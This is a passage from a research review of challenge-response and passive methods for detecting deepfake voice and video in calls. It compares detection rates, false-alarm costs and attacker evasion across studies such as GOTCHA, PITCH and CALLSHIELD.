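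Newer studies don't agree on how well people recognize fake voices. Müller and Choong collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people in an online game, and the players recognized 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the genuine clips. In a similar study in 2021, the figures were 72.9% and 72.7%, so people had become more suspicious of real voices without getting better at spotting fakes. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played the openings of scam calls to 22 people, who were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. They used just 16 clips from two human speakers and two stock AI voices, and nobody was being impersonated. The larger study is better evidence. It suggests that listeners notice many fakes but misjudge both real and fake voices too often to be a safeguard on their own.

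### The test of the system

For the main experiment, the team recorded 20 English speakers, who each spent more than an hour talking and performing nine tasks:

- singing
- humming a tune
- coughing
- clapping
- imitating an accent
- speaking with emotion
- varying their speed
- varying their volume
- talking while playing back a sound

This produced 3,317 genuine replies. The team then used StarGANv2-VC to convert the replies into the voices of six of the volunteers, which gave them 16,123 fakes. All the fakes in the experiment came from this one system.

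In the final test, the researchers combined the realism, task and identity checks, each set to a false alarm rate of 1%. They left out the time check because it is a simple limit. Depending on the task, the system caught 89% to 100% of the fakes and rejected 0% to 2.3% of the genuine replies, with an accuracy of 91% to 100%. The best passive detector, SpecRNet, caught 66% of the fakes in ordinary speech at a false alarm rate of 1%, with an accuracy of 71%.

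The detection rates are a better comparison than the accuracies, because accuracy depends on the share of fake items. With the numbers of real and fake speech clips the team lists, SpecRNet's detection and false alarm rates would give an accuracy of about 85%, so the 71% seems to come from a set with a larger share of fakes. The improvement in detection rate from 66% to at least 89% is still large, though for some tasks the combined system had a higher false alarm rate than SpecRNet.

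The tasks did not make every detector better. The team tried five detectors as the realism check and compared their AUCs on ordinary speech and on the tasks:

| Detector | Ordinary speech | Worst task | Best task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRNet | 0.952 | 0.538 (talking and clapping) | 0.922 (varying speed) |
| GMM-ASVspoof | 0.949 | 0.833 (coughing) | 0.978 (talking and clapping) |
| One-Class | 0.939 | 0.832 (coughing) | 0.967 (talking and clapping) |
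| Local Outlier Factor | 0.678 | 0.593 (singing) | 0.982 (coughing) |
| PC-DARTS | 0.551 | 0.507 (talking and playback) | 0.675 (humming) |

SpecRNet, the best detector on ordinary speech, did worse on every task. GMM-ASVspoof improved on five of the nine, but only slightly on most. One likely reason is that the detectors were trained on ordinary speech, so they may also have classed a genuine cough or clap as abnormal. An operator therefore has to match the detector to the task. The task check probably explains part of the system's success, since it catches replies in which the voice software failed to reproduce the tune or the cough, but the team did not report how many fakes each check caught in the combined test.

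The combined test also assumed a fairly simple attacker who sends every reply through the software. Yasur and colleagues tested the identity check separately by pairing recordings of different people, but the 89% to 100% results do not cover attackers who switch the software off for the task or mix in sounds from a second microphone. For clapping in particular, the result against a careful attacker would be much worse.

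### Screening calls without rejecting too many people

Mirsky and Lee's objection about false alarms applies to calls as well. Take the least favourable figures from the test, and suppose that a company screens 10,000 calls, of which 10 are fake:

10 × 0.89 ≈ 9 fakes caught

9,990 × 0.023 ≈ 230 genuine callers rejected

Only about one rejected caller in 27 would be an impostor. The two rates may come from different tasks, so combining them is pessimistic, and perhaps no single task would produce both. But each of the 230 people would have hummed or coughed for a machine and then been cut off, which is worse than seeing an unnecessary warning on a screen.

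Yasur and colleagues accepted that testing every caller is impractical in most settings and that a badly tuned system would become a hindrance. They proposed testing only suspicious or high-risk calls, such as those from unknown numbers, requests for money under an odd pretext, or people waiting to join a confidential meeting. This helps a great deal, because if 10 out of 100 screened calls are fake, the same rates give about 9 catches and 2 wrongly rejected callers. The user can also listen to the evidence before deciding what to do.

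Choosing which calls to test is difficult, because a rule that tests only callers outside the address book misses a fraudster who fakes a contact's number. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes this as a growing tactic. Google's response is an out-of-band defence of the kind that Frankovits and Mirsky had suggested. When a contact calls, their phone silently sends a confirmation to the phone it is calling. If the confirmation is missing, the receiving phone checks with the contact's real phone whether it is making a call, and warns the user if it isn't. The caller doesn't have to perform a task, but both people must use Google's phone app, and the check doesn't help with an impostor who calls from an unknown number.

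## How other researchers tested and used the work

Paperguide, a search service for scientific papers, listed 572 citations of Mirsky and Lee's survey in June 2026, though other services may count differently. The count shows that the survey is well known but not that it changed what researchers do, because many authors cite surveys only for background.

### The survey as a reference work

In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) call Mirsky and Lee's paper a comprehensive technical survey, but object that it doesn't deal with conceptual frameworks or with uses outside security. They criticize its scope rather than its definition of a deepfake. The criticism is only partly fair, because Mirsky and Lee mention uses such as film dubbing, and their definition says nothing about intent, so it covers a film studio's work as well as a fraudster's.

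Liu and colleagues' larger complaint is that narrower definitions treat every deepfake as a deception. They took the 1,000 papers that Google Scholar ranked highest for the subject, kept 826, and used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to extract and classify the definitions. Of the 659 papers that offered one, 94.7% described deepfakes as deceptive and 16.7% discussed other purposes. They argue that this emphasis obscures possible benefits in medicine and education, and makes it harder to regulate harmful uses without blocking useful ones. They reviewed by hand 120 papers for which the model's reasoning contradicted its answer, so the percentages may still include mistakes where the two agreed.

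Their own classification suits fake calls less well than the survey's. It separates transferring one person's identity to another from modifying a person's own image, and it counts a change of expression as modification. Expression reenactment therefore seems to fall under modification, although it gives an attacker control over somebody's identity just as a face swap does.

The influence of the arms-race argument is harder to trace. Mittal, Hegde and Memon also describe an arms race between detectors and generators in *GOTCHA* (2022), but they don't cite the survey. The clearest connection is in Mirsky's own lab, where Yasur and colleagues used a similar argument to justify their call test. Other teams responded more directly to the call test by trying their own tasks on other deepfake tools.

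### Video tasks

Mirsky's lab had only demonstrated its test on video. GOTCHA, from New York University, was a much larger experiment. The team filmed 47 people sitting normally and performing eight tasks, such as turning the head, covering the face with a hand and pressing a finger into a cheek. Each person then impersonated the other 46 using three programs. LIA animates a single photograph, FSGAN swaps faces without new training, and DeepFaceLab needs a separate model for each impersonated person. The team ended up with 56,247 videos, including the genuine recordings.

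The New York team probably came up with the idea independently of the lab. Mirsky posted his draft in August 2022, and the team posted the first version of its paper in October, which left little time to plan such a study in response. The final version, from May 2024, cites the lab's 2023 voice system but not Mirsky's draft. The team says its results corroborate the lab's claims for video calls.

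In the human test, 43 people judged whether the person in a clip had done the task and how fake the clip looked. Their combined scores separated fakes from genuine videos with an AUC of 0.886. The team left out LIA because it failed most tasks too obviously. Performing a task raised the suspicion score of DeepFaceLab fakes by 25%, but it also raised the score of genuine videos by 12%, so unusual behavior makes genuine videos look somewhat more suspicious too.

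Two existing detectors performed at or near chance on these videos, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.54. The team's own program reached 0.80 by checking picture quality and whether the task was visible. Missing tasks contributed about three times as much to the score as poor picture quality. Covering the face with a hand worked best, and turning the head worked worst. Mirsky's draft had suggested turning the head and pressing on the nose as example tasks. In this test, the average score against fakes was 27% for head turns and 83% for a finger on the cheek, the closest equivalent to pressing on the nose.

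The automated result is less useful for ordinary calls than it seems, because the program compares a fake with a genuine video of the impersonated person doing the same task. Somebody who receives an unexpected call has no such video. The human judges didn't need one, so their result is better evidence for the method.

Mittal and colleagues also simulated a more determined attacker. They trained DeepFaceLab for about three weeks on more varied footage and added a module that separates the face from objects in front of it. The improved fakes performed much better, especially with covered faces. The team then gave the judges a sequence of four tasks, and the suspicion scores rose to nearly 90%. But each additional task would also raise some suspicion of genuine callers, so this figure doesn't measure how many of them a four-task test would reject.

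### Voice tasks

The same group's audio study, *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024), responded directly to the lab's 2023 system. The researchers recruited 100 people, half on computers and half on phones, and recorded 18,600 samples of them speaking normally and performing 20 tasks. They used FreeVC, a newer voice converter that can copy a voice from one sentence, to turn these recordings into 1.6 million fakes.

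They gave each reply a score for how badly it had gone wrong:

degradation = ⅓ × [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)]

C is 1 if a recognition model finds the task in the reply and 0 if it doesn't. W is the share of the words' information that a transcription program loses, and R is the estimated sound quality on a five-point scale. Suppose a fraudster whispers as instructed, but the converter turns the whisper into a normal voice. C is then 0, and if W is 0.5 and R is 4, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.57. A genuine whisper with C = 1, W = 0.2 and R = 3 would score 0.2.

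This score had an AUC of only 0.56 on normal speech but averaged 0.887 on the ten best tasks. Speaking over instrumental music reached 0.98, while reading foreign words and speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth each reached 0.97. Clapping while speaking was useless at 0.51, partly because the converter turned claps into bursts of noise that the recognition model classified as claps.

The team reported that FreeVC had made six of the lab's nine tasks ineffective, and took this as a sign of how quickly deepfakes were improving. Coughing and imitating an accent did poorly, for example, while speaking with emotion still worked. But the team had changed both the converter and the scoring. It used an estimate of sound quality instead of a deepfake detector, which the lab had used, and it had no identity check. The team also retrained StarGANv2-VC, the converter from the lab's experiment, and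 reached an AUC of 0.882 against it. This combined figure doesn't show whether the six tasks would have failed against the older converter too. The experiment shows that the lab's list of tasks doesn't work under all conditions, but not how much of the failure was due to better fakes.

The score could also cause genuine callers to be labeled fake. In a later experiment, Mittal and colleagues labeled a reply fake if it scored above 0.25. A reply scores at least 0.33 if the recognition model fails to detect the task, however good the reply sounds. With unfamiliar speakers, the model that recognizes high-pitched speech missed a third of genuine attempts.

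That experiment tested whether people and software would do better together. On a difficult set of clips, half real and half fake, people were right 72.6% of the time, and 79.4% after seeing the software's verdict. Letting the software overrule people whenever it was more confident raised accuracy to 84.5%, but the software alone was right 87.7% of the time. Since people's judgment made the result less accurate, the reason to involve them is to leave them in control of the call. When people were wrong and the software was right, they changed their minds only 45.4% of the time.

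Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues found in *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024) that an attacker could evade a rebuilt version of the lab's system in roughly a third of attempts, and that retraining the system cut that rate to under 3%.

### A live test against newer face swaps

GOTCHA and PITCH both applied deepfake software to recordings, whereas Firc, Drtil and colleagues tested people during live sessions. Their October 2026 study from Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic, *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, credits Mirsky's 2022 draft with the principle and extends GOTCHA's evidence to newer tools.

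Six volunteers each recorded 6 genuine sessions and 12 attacks, in which a program replaced their face live, for a total of 108 sessions. Half of the attacks used DeepFaceLive, which runs a ready-made model of one impersonated person. The other half used FaceFusion, which works from reference photographs, and the team gave it four. The team matched the 24 impersonated people to the volunteers by gender and ethnic group.

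Each session began with two seconds of holding still, followed by five to nine actions in random order. The team scored the frames with a passive detector called UCF, which they did not retrain for either program. Its AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 when the team averaged its scores across the requested actions. Using only the first five actions gave almost the same result, 0.987.

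Some of this improvement may come from watching for longer. The study had no sessions in which people held still for as long as the actions lasted, so it can't separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of averaging over more footage. No single type of action came close to 0.988:

| Action | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
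| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combining two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Most of the differences between the tasks and holding still are too uncertain to support a ranking. The exception is covering the face, GOTCHA's best task, which made FaceFusion's fakes harder to detect. This is probably because Firc and colleagues had switched on a FaceFusion mask that leaves objects in front of the face out of the swap, so the viewer sees the real hand. They didn't repeat the test with the mask off, so they couldn't confirm this. They also made eight such comparisons without correcting for the greater chance of a false finding.

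If the mask is the cause, it weakens Mirsky's argument that an attacker would need new training examples for each unusual task. The program doesn't have to learn what a hand looks like as it crosses a face, because it can keep the camera's picture of the hand. The same approach might work for a mug or a pencil. In GOTCHA, an attacker needed weeks of training and plenty of footage to resist such tasks, whereas FaceFusion offers the mask as an option. The claim that challenges will outlast improvements in deepfakes therefore doesn't hold for every task. It remains plausible for a varied set of tasks that defenders regularly test against current tools. Head turns, the weakest task in GOTCHA's automated test, had the highest AUC against FaceFusion.

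Six people are too few for a firm conclusion. Four were in their twenties and two were about 50. All came from the same broad ethnic group, and they recorded in three rooms in daylight. Sessions with the same person resemble each other, so 108 sessions provide much less information than 108 different callers would. To account for this, the team calculated its margins of error by resampling people instead of sessions, but with only six people those margins are rough.

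The full system, which also required people to complete every action in time, accepted two attacks (2.8%) and rejected four genuine sessions (11.1%). With counts this small, a few different outcomes would change the percentages considerably. The true rejection rate may also be higher, because the team excluded sessions that ran out of time and didn't record how many there were. At 11.1%, a company that screened 10,000 calls, nearly all of them genuine, would turn away about 1,100 genuine callers.

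The study also provides some evidence on the survey's suggestion that defenders could recognize a live fake by the model's delay. The system took a median of 3.1 seconds to confirm an action in genuine sessions, 3.6 seconds with FaceFusion and 4.0 seconds with DeepFaceLive. Average response time alone separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.732. Response time worked best when people covered their faces, the task in which the image was least useful for detecting FaceFusion.

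Mirsky and Lee had proposed looking for the shortest delay that any attack could achieve, but Firc and colleagues measured only two programs on one computer. Their times include the person's reaction time and the delay from the software that presented the fake as webcam video. A faster computer could reduce the difference in response times, and a slow but genuine caller could look like an attacker. Response time is useful as additional evidence, but these results don't establish a minimum delay for attacks.

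### Alternatives to setting tasks

Other researchers have continued to improve passive detection for calls, which doesn't require the caller to do anything. In April 2026, Xue, Yi and colleagues published about 600 hours of real and fake speech in *RTCFake*. They played recordings through seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, and captured the audio that arrived at the other end. Detectors trained on this collection can learn how compression and noise suppression change a voice.

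The team measured the equal error rate, which is a detector's error rate when it is set to miss the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of genuine recordings. A detector trained only on original recordings had a rate of 5.4% on such recordings and 13.8% on transmitted ones. The team then trained it on pairs of the same speech before and after a call, and penalized it for representing the same speech sound differently in the two versions. This reduced the rate on calls to 6.8%, at which the detector would still wrongly flag about one in 15 genuine recordings.

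The detector also often failed on unfamiliar audio that no call service had altered. Even when trained on the best of eight older collections, it had an error rate of about 34% both before and after transmission. Training on call audio deals with the effects of the call, but the detector could still fail on speech from a new voice generator.

A caller's gaze is another passive signal in video calls, because the software can have access to what is on the caller's screen. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, estimated where callers were looking in relation to the other person's face. Their detector was right 82% of the time on recordings of 47 volunteers and deepfakes made from them.

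Another approach is to authenticate the caller's phone instead of judging the voice or face. In *CALLSHIELD* (January 2026), Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues presented a system that does this over an ordinary phone connection, without the internet. The two phones hide messages in the sound of the conversation, at one bit every 40 milliseconds. The receiving phone uses these messages to check whether the caller's phone has a secret key that the two people agreed on earlier. Without the key, even a fraudster who copies the voice perfectly fails the check.

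In tests under simulated phone conditions, genuine callers passed 99.2% of the time with clean sound and more than 95% with common distortions. No attacker without the key succeeded. The check took 63 seconds on average, so a cautious user would have to wait about a minute before discussing anything sensitive. Both people also need the software and a shared key before the call. A bank could arrange this when a customer opens an account, but the system can't verify a genuine caller whom the user has never dealt with.
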